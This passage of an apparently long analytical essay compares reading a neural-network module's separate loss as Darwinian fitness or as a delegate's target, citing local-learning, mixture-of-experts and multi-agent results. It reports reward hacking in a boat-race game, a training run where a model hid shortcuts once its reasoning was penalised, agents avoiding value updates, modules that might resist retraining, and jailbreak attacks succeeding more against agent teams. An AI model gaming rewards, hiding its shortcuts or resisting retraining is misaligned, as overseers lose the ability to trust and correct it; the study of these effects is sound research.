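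Scoring experts separately ignores how they work together. If two similar experts both score well, keeping both may waste a place that a lower-scoring but different expert could fill. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) instead chooses the experts to keep in a layer jointly, aiming to match the layer's original output, and can then adjust their weights to make up for the missing experts. Other engineers use evolutionary search to find a good set. As in PathNet, lists of modules then reproduce, and an expert survives if it belongs to the winning list.

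Pruning normally deletes experts without copying the survivors, so it is closer to filtering than to repeated natural selection. According to *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026), the router sends tokens that would have gone to a deleted expert to its next choice among the remaining experts. One method also moves groups of neurons from deleted experts into compatible survivors, so part of a deleted expert can remain in the model.

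### Loss and copying compared

The table sorts these methods by the loss or score that guides a module's improvement and by whether the method copies modules.

| | Shared loss or team score | Separate loss or own score |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies modules** | SANE; cooperative coevolution; most expert duplication | Eurisko; Vladar and Szathmáry's groups of neurons; experts for separate subjects |
| **Does not copy modules** | Ordinary backpropagation; PathNet; continual backpropagation; expert pruning | Gradient-isolated blocks |

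Selection among modules does not require a separate loss. SANE selects neurons by the average score of the complete networks they are used in, and engineers can make extra copies of the most important experts while the model trains on one shared loss. Nobody wrote a separate target for each SANE neuron. A defender of the fitness reading might argue that the neuron's average is a score of its own, but it differs from other neurons' averages only because the program keeps changing which neurons are combined.

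A separate loss is also not sufficient for Darwinian fitness. A gradient-isolated block has its own loss but leaves no copies. The experts for separate subjects have something close to their own loss and begin as copies, but each subject gets exactly one expert, regardless of how well the expert learns.

A module's survival can depend on a different measure from the loss that trains it. Continual backpropagation and most expert pruning train modules on a shared loss but delete them according to separate scores, which determine what kind of module survives. H59 did well under a score that depended on credit for discoveries, but it would have failed the test in *How Many Experts Are Enough?*, because switching it off would not have made the program perform any worse.

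An engineer could add selection to a gradient-isolated network by training several versions of its first block and repeatedly replacing the version with the highest separate loss with a copy of the one with the lowest. The separate loss would then determine how many copies each version left. A version that lowered its own loss by discarding information that later blocks needed could spread even if it raised the final network's error. Selecting versions by the final network's error instead would remove that advantage, even if each version still trained on its separate loss.

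## Whether a module is an agent, and which gap the delegation reading explains

The delegation reading also has to be tested against its own definitions. In economists' models, an agent has preferences before anyone hires it, knows things the principal doesn't, dislikes effort and can turn the job down. A module usually starts as a set of random numbers, and the training code rewrites those numbers at every step. If the theory needs all four features, little of it applies to modules.

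### Preferences before the contract

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI system's reward function to an employment contract, but first concede a difference. Employees have their own aims, and pay exists to make them put the employer's aims first. An AI system's designer sets its goal, so in principle the system's goal and the designer's should not conflict.

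Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the designer sets only the stated goal, which may differ from what the designer wants. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, the system learned to circle around targets that earned points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such a system weakly strategic because it does well by its own measure even when that leaves the designer worse off. A strongly strategic system, which is so far hypothetical, would also rewrite its rewards or manipulate people.

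Baker's model of distorted incentives doesn't need prior preferences either. The agent puts effort into whatever raises the measure, regardless of what it cared about before, so an agent with no prior preferences would misdirect its effort in the same way.

The lack of prior preferences does make one remedy easier. Economists sometimes recommend selling the firm to the agent, who pays a lump sum, keeps all the profits and so gains from every improvement. Many employees couldn't afford this or wouldn't want the risk. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's equivalent for an AI system is to give it the true objective, which for a module means the shared loss. A module needs no savings, so the only obstacle is the engineer's costs.

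Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, cast nature as a principal that designs a person's utility function (a ranking of outcomes). They find the comparison illuminating but say that the principal–agent literature offers no formal results they can use, because an employer cannot shape an employee's tastes, while nature in their model could attach a reward to any action. They consider their model closer to the theory of delegation, which studies when to leave a decision to someone who knows more.

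An engineer has the same power over a module, so this objection applies to modules too. It means that the theorems about the best contract for a self-interested worker don't apply, but the arithmetic of distortion still does.

### Private information

Rayo and Robson's own result concerns information that nature and the individual cannot pass to each other. Over a long evolutionary history, nature has accumulated information that food helps people survive, while the individual knows where the food is today. Rayo and Robson ask why people enjoy food for its own sake instead of valuing it only as a means to having children. They show that adding a direct taste for some things to a concern for offspring can produce the best choice.

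Suppose x hours of gathering add 3x − x²/2 to a person's expected fitness, but the person underrates the food and expects only 2x − x²/2. If they cared only about fitness, they would gather for 2 hours and gain 4. If they also valued the enjoyment of each hour at 1, they would gather for 3 hours and gain 4.5 in fitness. An agent that lacks information can therefore serve the principal better with an objective that differs from the principal's.

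By the same logic, a specification gap isn't always a fault. A separate loss might build in something the engineer knows but a small set of training examples doesn't show. Whether this helps depends on whether the engineer is right about it.

Economists more often worry about information the agent hides, so the engineer's full access to a module looks like a serious objection to the delegation reading. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains that, in the idealised economic model, a principal with the same information as the agent can write a contract that gets the agent to act correctly even if their goals differ. An agent with the same incentives as the principal may still do the wrong thing if their information differs. Competing interests are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal–agent problem. By that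 standard, a bad loss in a fully visible module is only a badly written contract.

Work on AI agents offers limited help with this objection. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) predicts that AI agents will have information their principals lack, but it is about systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. Rauba and colleagues argue that utility maximisation may describe language-model agents better than it describes people, because developers train those agents to optimise objective functions. Their doubts about inferring a model's intentions matter less here, because a block of image filters may not have intentions.

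A better reply is that being able to compute something is different from knowing it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that contracts are incomplete partly because people fail to think of every circumstance, and because thinking, drafting and enforcement cost money. Similarly, an engineer who skips the full backward pass to save compute doesn't learn the angle between the module's gradient and the network's. The engineer can fix this by spending more compute on measurement. Contracts that pay agents to reveal what they know wouldn't help, because the module has no private information.

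### Effort, refusal and rents

Holmstrom's trade-off between incentives and risk doesn't apply to a module, which has no aversion to work or risk, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's result about neglected tasks can still apply. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use that result to discuss a self-driving car, which is easy to reward for arriving quickly but hard to reward for making room for other drivers. A designer may therefore do better with a weaker reward for speed than with the strongest one available.

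Unlike a worker, who can turn down a job, a module can't refuse to be trained. A worker with private information can often get more than the minimum needed to keep them from going elsewhere, an excess economists call a rent. A module earns nothing it could spend and keeps no reward when training ends. Results about participation and rents therefore don't apply to it.

In the wider debate about AI risk, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a scenario in which delegating to AI leaves people much worse off. The economist Robin Hanson argued that this scenario implies far larger rents than economists' models suggest. Christiano replied that ordinary rents would be enough, because AI systems could use them to gain influence and the serious harm could come later, in a conflict outside the original job. Both have in mind an agent that can carry its gains from one situation to another, which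 a block in a network cannot do.

The economic models are also poor at predicting whether a principal will overlook something. Most of them assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. A modeller can easily drop this assumption and suppose that the principal has missed a harmful action that pays well, but then the conclusion that the agent may take it follows directly from what the modeller supposed. Likewise, an engineer can't use a theorem about contracts to find out whether a particular loss has a harmful shortcut. The engineer has to examine the loss or train the module and see.

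### Whether the metaphor earns its place

With so many of the assumptions gone, it's fair to ask why anyone should keep the language of delegation. *The evolution of happiness* (Collins, 2013) makes a similar complaint about Rayo and Becker's theory, which casts nature as the principal. Collins notes that evolutionary biologists generally don't use the metaphor and that it makes difficult work harder to follow. He isn't convinced that the benefits justify the added complication. The complaint has some force for modules too, since one can predict whether a small step will help the network from the dot product of two gradients, without referring to a principal or an agent.

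But the principal–agent metaphor is less literal for nature than for engineers. Natural selection has no purpose, and Rayo and Robson say that nature's "choice" stands for a long process of trial and error among heritable utility functions. An engineer does choose a loss to get something done, so the principal is literal and only the agent is figurative. The economic work also covers practical questions that the gradient formula doesn't, such as where to divide a job and when to pay for an audit. Its answers are hypotheses to test on networks, because the proofs depend on assumptions that modules don't meet.

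### What responds to the loss

Even if the agent is figurative, something still has to respond to the incentive. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, the paper treats the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the learned policy, because the policy stays fixed once training stops.

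This applies to the module with a separate loss in the earlier toy network. With the first multiplier at 2 and a target of 4, the gradient is −2 and the multiplier rises. If the engineer changes the target to 1, the gradient becomes +1 and the multiplier falls. The module and gradient descent together adapt to the loss, but without further training the multiplier stays at 2 whatever the target is.

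The test also shows what the combination aims at. As before, reversing the sign of the second multiplier leaves the first module's update unchanged, so the combination responds to the separate loss and not to the loss of the whole network. A delegate exists in this sense, and gradient descent is an essential part of that delegate.

However, separate objectives don't always put a system's parts in conflict. Kenton and colleagues analyse an actor that chooses actions by a critic's scores, while the critic tries to predict the rewards. Suppose one action earns 3 and another earns 5. An accurate critic gives them those scores, and the actor picks the second. If the first action's reward rises to 6, the critic raises that action's score and the actor switches, but the actor wouldn't switch if the critic's scores stayed fixed. By their test, the actor and critic are two agents. The actor aims at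 high scores and the critic at accurate predictions, and neither aims at the reward itself.

Yet the actor and critic together do seem to pursue the reward. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) proved for a one-step version that a simpler model with a single reward-maximising agent correctly captures how the pair responds to changes. The critic's loss differs from the reward, but the two objectives fit together because the critic keeps learning how much reward the actor's choices produce. The first block of a gradient-isolated network receives no such information from later blocks, so a similar fit isn't guaranteed.

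Jørgensen and colleagues also warn that if any utility function is allowed, anything can count as an agent, because a utility function that gives every outcome the same value makes every choice optimal. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about a bottle cap, which perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Saying that a module has an objective is informative only if the objective helps us predict something, such as how the module would respond to a change.

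### From a loss to a goal

None of this shows that a module pursues its loss. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which shapes a statue without resembling it. A loss likewise shapes a network's circuits but need not resemble the goals the network ends up with. In Turner's earlier essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, a reward for picking up trash strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising trash and moving towards it, but the update does not require the system to value the reward.

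Turner was writing about whole agents, and the earlier essay concerns one family of reinforcement learning methods, but the argument fits an isolated block at least as well. If the block's loss measures errors in predicting the next word, training gives the block features that help with that prediction. The block doesn't need to represent the error, let alone want to reduce it.

The main reply is that gradient descent moves towards lower loss, so a lower loss is good evidence about what training will produce. If one set of features would bring a block's loss to 0.2 and another only to 0.5, there's reason to expect training to produce the first. The reply is stronger for systems that understand their situation, because such a system may score higher by aiming at reward than by aiming at the task wherever the two differ, and training would then favour aiming at reward.

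Turner argues that selecting for something doesn't guarantee a system that pursues it. Evolution selected people for genetic fitness, but people don't generally make fitness their aim. This is a good answer to the claim that a trained system must pursue its reward. But the specification gap requires only the more modest claim that training favors whatever lowers the loss. If discarding some information lowers a block's loss, training will tend to make the block discard it, whether or not later blocks could have used it. If a simple filter and a goal-directed search would give the block the same loss, though, we can't tell from the loss alone which one it has learned.

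The likelihood of reward-seeking also depends on what a system knows before training begins. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning starts. A module that starts from random weights does not yet have that concept.

It also matters whether a module can control what it experiences. Turner imagines an agent that has earned rewards for finding raspberries and now faces a maze with a blueberry that gives a hundred times the reward. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would change its tastes, it might stay out of the maze to avoid the update. One critic objected that an agent able to foresee the update would also foresee the larger reward and pursue it. The dispute doesn't arise in an ordinary gradient-isolated network, because the dataset and the earlier blocks determine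 what a block receives. A worker policy in hierarchical reinforcement learning, however, chooses actions, so it has some influence over its own training data.

Hubinger and colleagues call what a system is optimized to do its purpose, and what it optimizes for, if anything, its goal. A separate loss gives a module a purpose. The specification gap therefore exists as soon as the engineer writes a loss that differs from the objective for the whole network, and gradient descent can exploit that gap even if the module never has a goal. A learned-goal gap can arise only if the module also learns to pursue something. The delegation reading explains the specification gap, but not how a module comes to have a goal.

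The learned-goal gap can partly offset the specification gap. At the helpline that rates its clerks on calls per hour, a clerk who has come to care about callers will serve them better than the rating encourages. Turner suggests that human values similarly came from a failure to align with the brain's own reward system. An engineer who removed only the learned-goal gap would get a module whose learned goal matched a bad loss.

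### Parts and whole models

The usual account of learned goals doesn't fit modules well, because Hubinger and colleagues normally use "mesa-optimizer" to mean the whole trained model, not a part of it. The distinction makes sense under a shared loss. Training may favor a model that plans because planning can improve performance, but it's unclear why performance would improve if one part of the model became an agent with its own aims. Some people doubt this argument because a complicated training process might produce subagents.

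When a stop-gradient isolates a block, gradient descent trains the block and its auxiliary network much as it would train a complete model, with the separate loss as the base objective. If the block learned to search for outputs that scored well on some internal standard, it would meet the definition of a mesa-optimizer, even though it's only part of a larger network. This seems more plausible for a worker policy, whose task may reward planning, than for a layer that detects edges in images.

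A search could also span several blocks, with an early block proposing options and a later one scoring them. No single block would then be the optimizer, and no single separate loss would be the search's base objective. The natural substitute is the sum of all the losses, but training wouldn't fully apply that sum to the search, because training would never use the later block's errors to correct the earlier block.

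## What happened when modules were trained on their own losses

Splitting a network into separately trained modules usually makes it somewhat less accurate, for several possible reasons. A module's loss may be a distorted measure of its usefulness to the network, so that lowering it removes something the network needs. Each module may do reasonable work that doesn't fit with the rest. Or variants of a module may compete, and the ones that spread may make the network worse.

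The change that repairs a network is a clue to what caused the failure. If changing a module's loss is enough to repair it, the old loss was probably distorted. If the modules need information about one another, they were probably poorly coordinated. Competition among variants is an unlikely cause in an ordinary gradient-isolated network because it has only one version of each module.

### Early results with images

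In 2019, Belilovsky and colleagues showed that training a network one layer at a time can work on a hard task. They tested the method mainly on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. An 11-layer network trained this way chose the right category for 67.6% of the test photographs, compared with 67.9% for the same network trained end to end.

The result depended on the temporary classifier that supplied each layer's loss. In an eight-layer design, accuracy was 58.1% with a linear classifier, 65.7% when the classifier had one extra layer and 69.7% when it had two, though the networks also differed in other ways. With a linear classifier, a layer's loss falls when its output makes the categories easy to separate immediately. On a smaller set of images, layers trained this way made the fastest progress at first, but deeper in the network they fell behind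 layers trained with larger classifiers. A larger classifier better approximates the later layers, so its loss better reflects how useful the layer is to them.

A few networks did better with separately trained modules than with end-to-end training. Duan and Príncipe list a 19-layer network that reached 70.8% on ImageNet when trained as two modules, against 69.7% when trained end to end.

In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning* (2021), Wang, Ni and colleagues found a much larger drop in accuracy. They divided a 32-layer network into equal modules, gave each module a simple classifier, and tested the network on small images in ten categories. The error rate was 7.37% with end-to-end training, 10.30% with two modules, 16.07% with four and 24.59% with sixteen.

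To find out why, they measured how much information survived at each layer, using one extra network to reconstruct the image from the layer's output and another to predict the category. In the network trained end to end, information about the image declined gradually across layers, but information about the category did not. In the separately trained network, the first few modules lost a lot of both. Those modules scored better on the task than the early layers of the end-to-end network, but the later modules could add little because the early ones had discarded information they needed.

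For example, suppose an image's correct category depends on whether two of its features match, and neither feature alone helps predict it. If the first module is too small to compare the features and its classifier is linear, keeping them doesn't lower its loss. The module may use its limited space for something else, even though a later module could have made the comparison.

Wang and colleagues left the gradients blocked and changed only the loss:

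new loss = −λ₁ I(h, x) − λ₂ I(h, y)

Here h is the module's output, x is the image and y is its category. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts. The new loss rewards a module for preserving information about the image as well as for identifying the category. Networks whose modules were trained separately with this loss were competitive with end-to-end training on five datasets and used less than 40% as much memory. Performance dropped sharply when λ₁ was close to zero. The original loss was a distorted measure, since a better loss largely solved the problem without any gradient from later modules.

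### The gap in language models

By 2026, researchers had measured how much worse language models perform when their modules are trained on separate losses. They usually report perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. When Moon and colleagues split a 400-million-parameter model into two blocks with simple auxiliary networks, perplexity was about 4% higher than with end-to-end training. With four blocks, it was about 12% higher. Their best auxiliary designs reduced these gaps to about 3% and 6%, but they trained each configuration only once.

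Yin and colleagues worked with larger models, in which every module predicts through a copy of the final readout. At two billion parameters, separate losses raised perplexity by 3.1% with two modules and 6.1% with four. With four modules, the increase was larger in the 340-million-parameter model, at 11.2%.

The four blocks in Moon and colleagues' models had nearly the same loss, so the later blocks barely improved on the first block's next-token predictions. This resembles the pattern in Wang and colleagues' image networks, but Moon and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly show that the first block discarded information.

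Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence of distortion. In a smaller model with two blocks, they added a contrastive task to the first block's loss, which rewards recognising a true match among decoys. The block could do this using a token's position and the identity of the document, without learning anything about what came next. The loss therefore rewarded a shortcut that was of little use to the network, and the gap to end-to-end training rose from 0.028 to 0.154 nats (the unit of the loss) per token. A gap of 0.154 nats means about 17% higher perplexity.

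A loss further from the network's own objective can also help, depending on which blocks it is applied to. Moon and colleagues trained some blocks to predict the token after next as well as the next one, although the finished model predicts only the next. In a model with four blocks and 400 million parameters, adding this task to the first block alone reduced the gap from 0.075 to 0.062 nats, while adding it to every block except the last increased the gap to 0.086. Moon and colleagues suggest that looking further ahead preserves information that the many remaining layers can use, but that near the end of the network it competes with predicting the next token.

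Experiments by Yin and colleagues point to poor coordination instead. In a 40-million-parameter model, they rotated a trained readout differently for each module. This makes each module use a different internal code without limiting the predictions it can express. Perplexity rose by up to 13.3 points compared with their usual method. In a related test, they gave all the modules the same random readout instead of a different one each, and perplexity fell by up to 12.0 points. The modules had the same task throughout, so the improvement came from sharing a code.

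Poor coordination and distortion are hard to separate completely. Yin and colleagues measured the angle between each module's gradient and the gradient backpropagation would have sent it, and found that the angle was smaller when modules shared a readout. When modules use different codes, a change that lowers one module's loss is less likely to lower the whole network's loss.

Some methods use a local measure that is much further from the final task. In the Forward-Forward algorithm, each layer learns to produce strong activity for genuine examples and weak activity for false ones. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026) reports that improved versions have reached 90.62% accuracy but still do worse than backpropagation, and that almost all tests used images of only 32 by 32 pixels. *The Price of Locality* (2026) tries to explain why Forward-Forward does worse. The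 gap alone doesn't show whether the local measure or poor coordination between layers causes it.

### Groups of neurons in the same layer

Engineers can also split a layer into groups of neurons and give each group its own loss. Patel, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2023), in *Local Learning with Neuron Groups*, tried this in a six-layer image network. Accuracy fell from 92.25% with one loss per layer to 91.63% with the fewest groups and 88.91% with the most. Each group still received the outputs of all the groups in the previous layer.

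Patel and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to duplication. Groups trained on the same task with the same input tend to learn similar features, and a second copy of a feature adds little. They tested two remedies on a version with at least six groups in every divided layer, which had scored 89.8%. The first penalized groups for making similar wrong guesses, such as both ranking "dog" as the next most likely answer for a picture of a cat. This raised accuracy to 90.6%. In the second, each group's auxiliary network also received the other groups' outputs, with gradients still blocked, and accuracy reached 91.9%.

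The groups coordinated poorly because the original loss was a fair measure of how well each group did alone but did not reflect what the others already provided. Selection maintains variety among SANE's neurons, but nothing pushed the groups in Patel and colleagues' network to differ until the researchers added the penalty.

Making the network wider also closed the gap. At three times the original width, the six-group version scored 93.28%, against 93.27% with one loss per layer. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) reports a similar effect in networks that learn without labels. These results fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's point that distorted incentives do the most damage when tasks compete for the same attention. A wide layer may have room for both the features that lower its own loss and the information that later layers need.

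### Keeping every expert busy

In mixture-of-experts models, modules compete under a shared loss. An expert that gets more tokens early in training may improve faster, so the router chooses it even more often and the other experts learn very little.

Engineers often add a load-balancing loss to prevent this. A common form is:

balancing loss = α N Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is expert i's share of the tokens, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it, and α is the weight on the loss. Suppose there are four experts and Pᵢ equals fᵢ. If all four get the same share, the balancing loss is α × 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = α. If one gets 70% of the tokens and the others get 10% each, the loss is 2.08α.

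The balancing loss is a kind of policing, but it does not depend on which expert is best for a token. If a text contains a lot of code, it may be best for the router to send most of it to the same few experts, but the loss penalizes this. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* described this trade-off and replaced the loss with an adjustable bias added to each expert's score. The program lowers the bias for overused experts and raises it for underused ones.

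Suppose a token's scores are 0.6 for one expert and 0.5 for another, and the router picks only one. If the first expert is overloaded and has a bias of −0.15, its adjusted score is 0.45, so the token goes to the second. The bias affects only this choice. The model still uses the original score of 0.5 to weight the second expert's output, and balancing contributes no gradient.

The paper found that using a bias gave both a better balance and better predictions than the balancing loss. This suggests that the loss had been pulling parameters away from what was best for prediction. The bias still has a drawback, because it can send a token to its second-choice expert. An expert that wins more tokens gets more training but leaves no extra copies, so its success isn't fitness in the biological sense.

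### When every local objective favours staying put

In a real network, many things change at once, which makes it hard to isolate what a bad local objective does. Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, give an example with only two blocks. Each block can take the value 0 or 1, and the loss for the whole is:

F = (1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂) + ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

Both blocks start at 0, where F is 2. If one block moves to 1, F falls to 1 + ¼ = 1.25. If both move, F falls to 0. But each block's local objective is its own value, which is lowest at 0, so both blocks stay there however long they search. If the values could vary smoothly, the local gradient and the gradient of F would be 180 degrees apart at the starting point.

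The remedy is to add a correction to the local objective. Moving one block raises its local objective by 1 but lowers F by 0.75, so the correction for that move is −1.75. Once the first block has moved, moving the second lowers F by 1.25, so its correction becomes −2.25. The right correction depends on whether the other block has moved, so an engineer can't always write a good local objective before training begins.

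This failure is a distorted measure. Two further examples from Ilin and Richtárik involve coordination. In the first, the loss is:

F = (1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂) + 3x₁x₂

From (0, 0), either block can lower the whole system's loss F from 2 to 1 by moving alone, but if both move at once, F rises to 3. Small training steps largely avoid this problem. If both values rise by only 0.01, the first two terms of F fall by 0.02 in total, while the last term rises by only 0.0003.

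In the other example, F is 1 at (0, 0), 2 if either block moves alone, and 0 if both move. Even perfect corrections don't help, because neither block can lower F by moving alone. This problem isn't specific to separate losses, since the gradient of one smooth version, F = 1 + x₁ + x₂ − 3x₁x₂, also favours staying at (0, 0).

Ilin and Richtárik tested their method on teams of language-model agents planning routes for nine robots. Each of three agents controlled three robots, and a coordinator accepted only changes that improved the whole plan. When agents knew about collisions with other agents' robots, all 40 runs ended with every robot delivered and no collisions. Without that information, 2 of 20 runs ended that way. In 13 of those 20 runs, the plan stopped changing because every agent's part was already the best possible by its own local objective.

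The coordinator's check stopped the plan from getting worse, but it didn't lead the agents to look for better routes. In principle, engineers could likewise reject any module update that raised the network's loss, but the module would still need another signal to learn which updates would lower it.

A team can also fail without any separate training. In *Train Locally, Learn Together*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on harmful requests, first alone and then in teams of copies with different instructions. The attacks succeeded 59.1% of the time against the model alone, 81.7% against a team working in sequence and 86.7% against a team whose final agent combined the others' work. The team members had identical weights, so the increase came from how they worked together. Chen and colleagues argue that training each role separately is not equivalent to training the system,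 because each agent's messages change the next agent's task.

### Two objectives and one answer

In the examples so far, each module or agent has its own part to change. In *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle, 2025), two agents take turns revising the same answer, which is a list of numbers. Each agent is a one-layer transformer trained to imitate a step of gradient descent, and at each turn it moves the answer towards its own target.

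If the agents pull equally hard in every direction and take small steps, they end up near the midpoint between their targets, so each misses by half the distance. When both targets have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, the final error is:

error = sin(θ/2)

The error is 0.5 at 60 degrees, about 0.71 at 90 degrees, and 1 at 180 degrees. More generally, Cosentino and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the error that never fall as the angle grows, and in 1,000 simulated interactions the error rose with the angle.

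The agents can share the error unequally. If one pulls three times as hard as the other in some direction, it misses its target there by a quarter of the distance between their two targets, and the other misses by three quarters. If only one pulls in that direction, it reaches its target exactly. In another version, a helper agent changes its objective at every turn to suit the main agent. This removes the lasting error, and the main agent reaches its target faster than it would alone.

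This angle differs from the one in Baker's model, which compares a delegate's measure with the principal's purpose, because neither target here belongs to a larger whole. The result also doesn't apply directly to gradient-isolated blocks, since they never overwrite one another's parameters. It applies more closely to a router trained on both a prediction loss and a balancing loss, which can change the same parameters in different directions. Neither case requires any variant to spread.

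### Separate objectives that serve the whole

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, built a simulated animal with four bodily needs. It moved around a grid where four resources were concentrated in different places, and each need grew as the animal's internal level of the matching resource fell. They compared a single network, which learned from one reward that combined all four needs, with a modular system of equal size, in which four networks were each rewarded for meeting one need.

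The modular system added up its networks' estimates of each move's value and chose the move with the highest total. Suppose there are only two networks, one for food and one for water. Going east is worth 3 for food and 0 for water, going west is worth 0 for food and 3 for water, and going north is worth 2 for each. The totals are 3, 3 and 4, so the system goes north, although neither network gives that move its highest estimate.

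Learners of this kind usually have to make random moves early on to avoid settling too soon on a poor habit. The single network did better with more of this exploration, but the modular system did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module leads the system to places the other modules wouldn't have, so the water module also learns about the area during a trip for food. The modular system also reached stable levels sooner. When the researchers fixed one internal level halfway through training at a value the networks had never seen, the modular system kept the other three levels steady, while the single network was disrupted and didn't clearly recover.

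The four rewards don't add up to the combined one. Combined need was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the distances from the ideal levels. If two levels are off by 3 and 4 and the rest are ideal, the separate needs are 9 and 16, which add up to 25, but the combined need is √(81 + 256), or about 18.4. The system still did better despite this specification gap, but it did so in a small simulated world with a simple rule for combining the modules' advice, which a stack of blocks in a language model lacks.

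Adi Livnat and Nicholas Pippenger made a more general argument in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents* (2006). They analysed decision-making systems mathematically and found that, when a brain has physiological limits, the best design for a single purpose can contain agents that conflict with one another. Natural selection could therefore produce internal conflict even if it acted only on whole animals. For the fitness reading, this means that conflict between parts is not evidence that the parts themselves have been under selection.

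### A penalty on written reasoning

A training signal can change what it measures without achieving its purpose. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 13, 2026) describes a large language model's training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

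The failure looks like a distorted measure, because the model could reduce the penalty by taking shortcuts without mentioning them in its reasoning. But written reasoning is an output of the model, not a module. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, and no stop-gradient prevents a penalty on one from changing the other.

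## Which reading better informs worries about inner misalignment

On either reading, a module can score well on its own loss and still harm the network. The readings differ on when the harm begins, what makes it grow, and where an investigator should look for it.

On the delegation reading, a single module can cause harm from the first training step if the gradient of its loss points more than 90 degrees away from the gradient of the network's loss. On the fitness reading, taken in the biological sense, harm can begin only once a module exists in several versions and some leave more copies than others. Suppose 1% of a block's versions discard useful information, and this gives them 10% more copies than the rest in every round. The ratio of harmful versions to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 10% a round, so the harmful ones are in the majority after 49 rounds. Without copying, they stay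 at 1%. On the delegation reading, the number of rounds doesn't matter. Harm depends on how strongly training optimizes a distorted measure, just as tripling the best bonus in Gibbons's model turned a surplus into a loss.

Neither reading requires any part to represent a goal. A meiotic driver has no goal, and a block doesn't need one to discard information. Either reading can therefore explain how a module harms a network without explaining inner misalignment, in which a trained model pursues something other than its training objective.

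The readings also differ on what happens after an engineer corrects a bad loss. On the principal–agent reading, a module whose behaviour depends on its target should follow the new target. On the Darwinian reading, selection can favour versions that are hard to change or remove, so a long history of copying and deletion might leave modules that resist retraining.

| | Loss as fitness | Loss as a delegate's target |
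|---|---|---|
| Harm can begin | once some versions leave more copies than others | at the first training step |
| Harm grows with | rounds of copying | how far training pushes down a distorted loss |
| A part must represent a goal | no | no |
| After the engineer corrects the loss | some modules may resist retraining | modules should follow the new loss |
| What to examine | which versions spread, and whether the network does better without them | the loss itself, and the angle between its gradient and the network's |

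For an ordinary gradient-isolated network, the right-hand column is more useful, because there are no versions to count.

### Remedies from biology

Under fair meiosis, an allele can spread only by helping the organism reproduce. In a network where every module leaves exactly one successor, transmission is already even, so an equivalent of fair meiosis would change nothing. It matters when engineers copy modules, since they can base the number of copies on how whole networks with randomly chosen members perform, as SANE does, rather than on a score that a module can raise by itself.

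Dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step, is a closer counterpart to reshuffling. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) compares it to a theory of why organisms have sex. In that theory, sex breaks up sets of genes that work only together, which favours functions that need just a few genes at a time. With dropout, if each unit has an even chance of being on, a feature that needs ten particular units has them all in about one step in a thousand, while a feature that needs two has both in one step in four. In one network with two layers of 2,000 units, dropout reduced the error rate from 31.05% to 29.62%. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (2025) finds in a simplified model that the best amount of dropout rises with the number of hidden units, which fits this explanation. It also finds that too much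 dropout prevents units from specialising.

But dropout makes no copies, and it doesn't change the loss. If a block lowers its separate loss by discarding information, it will usually still do so with half its units switched off. Two other effects are speculative. Dropout might break up a group of units that protected one another from training updates, or it might favour groups that are harder to remove because they have spare copies of every part.

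Policing carries over better. Rejecting any block update that raises the network's loss requires only forward passes. These don't have to store every layer's results, so much of the memory saving remains. But the checks take time, and checking on a small batch of examples may wrongly accept or reject an update.

### Rewarding a part for the difference it makes

Incentive theory's main remedy is a better measure. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, asked how to give each router in a data network its own objective so that the routers, by pursuing those objectives, raise the score G of the whole network.

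Even when the separate objectives add up to G, pursuing each one separately can make G worse. In one of their examples, six drivers travel between two towns by two routes. Each route has one stretch that costs 10 times the number of cars on it and another that costs 50 plus the number of cars. With three drivers on each route, every trip costs 83. A new link, costing 10 plus the number of cars, then lets drivers use both of the stretches that cost 10 times the number of cars. Once no driver can gain by switching, two take the link, two take each old route, and every trip costs 92. The total cost is the sum of the drivers' costs, yet the drivers' efforts to reduce their own costs have raised it from 498 to 552.

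Suppose one driver switches from the link to an old route. That driver's trip now costs 93, so a driver who cares only about their own cost will stay on the link. But the total cost falls to 524 because the others meet less traffic.

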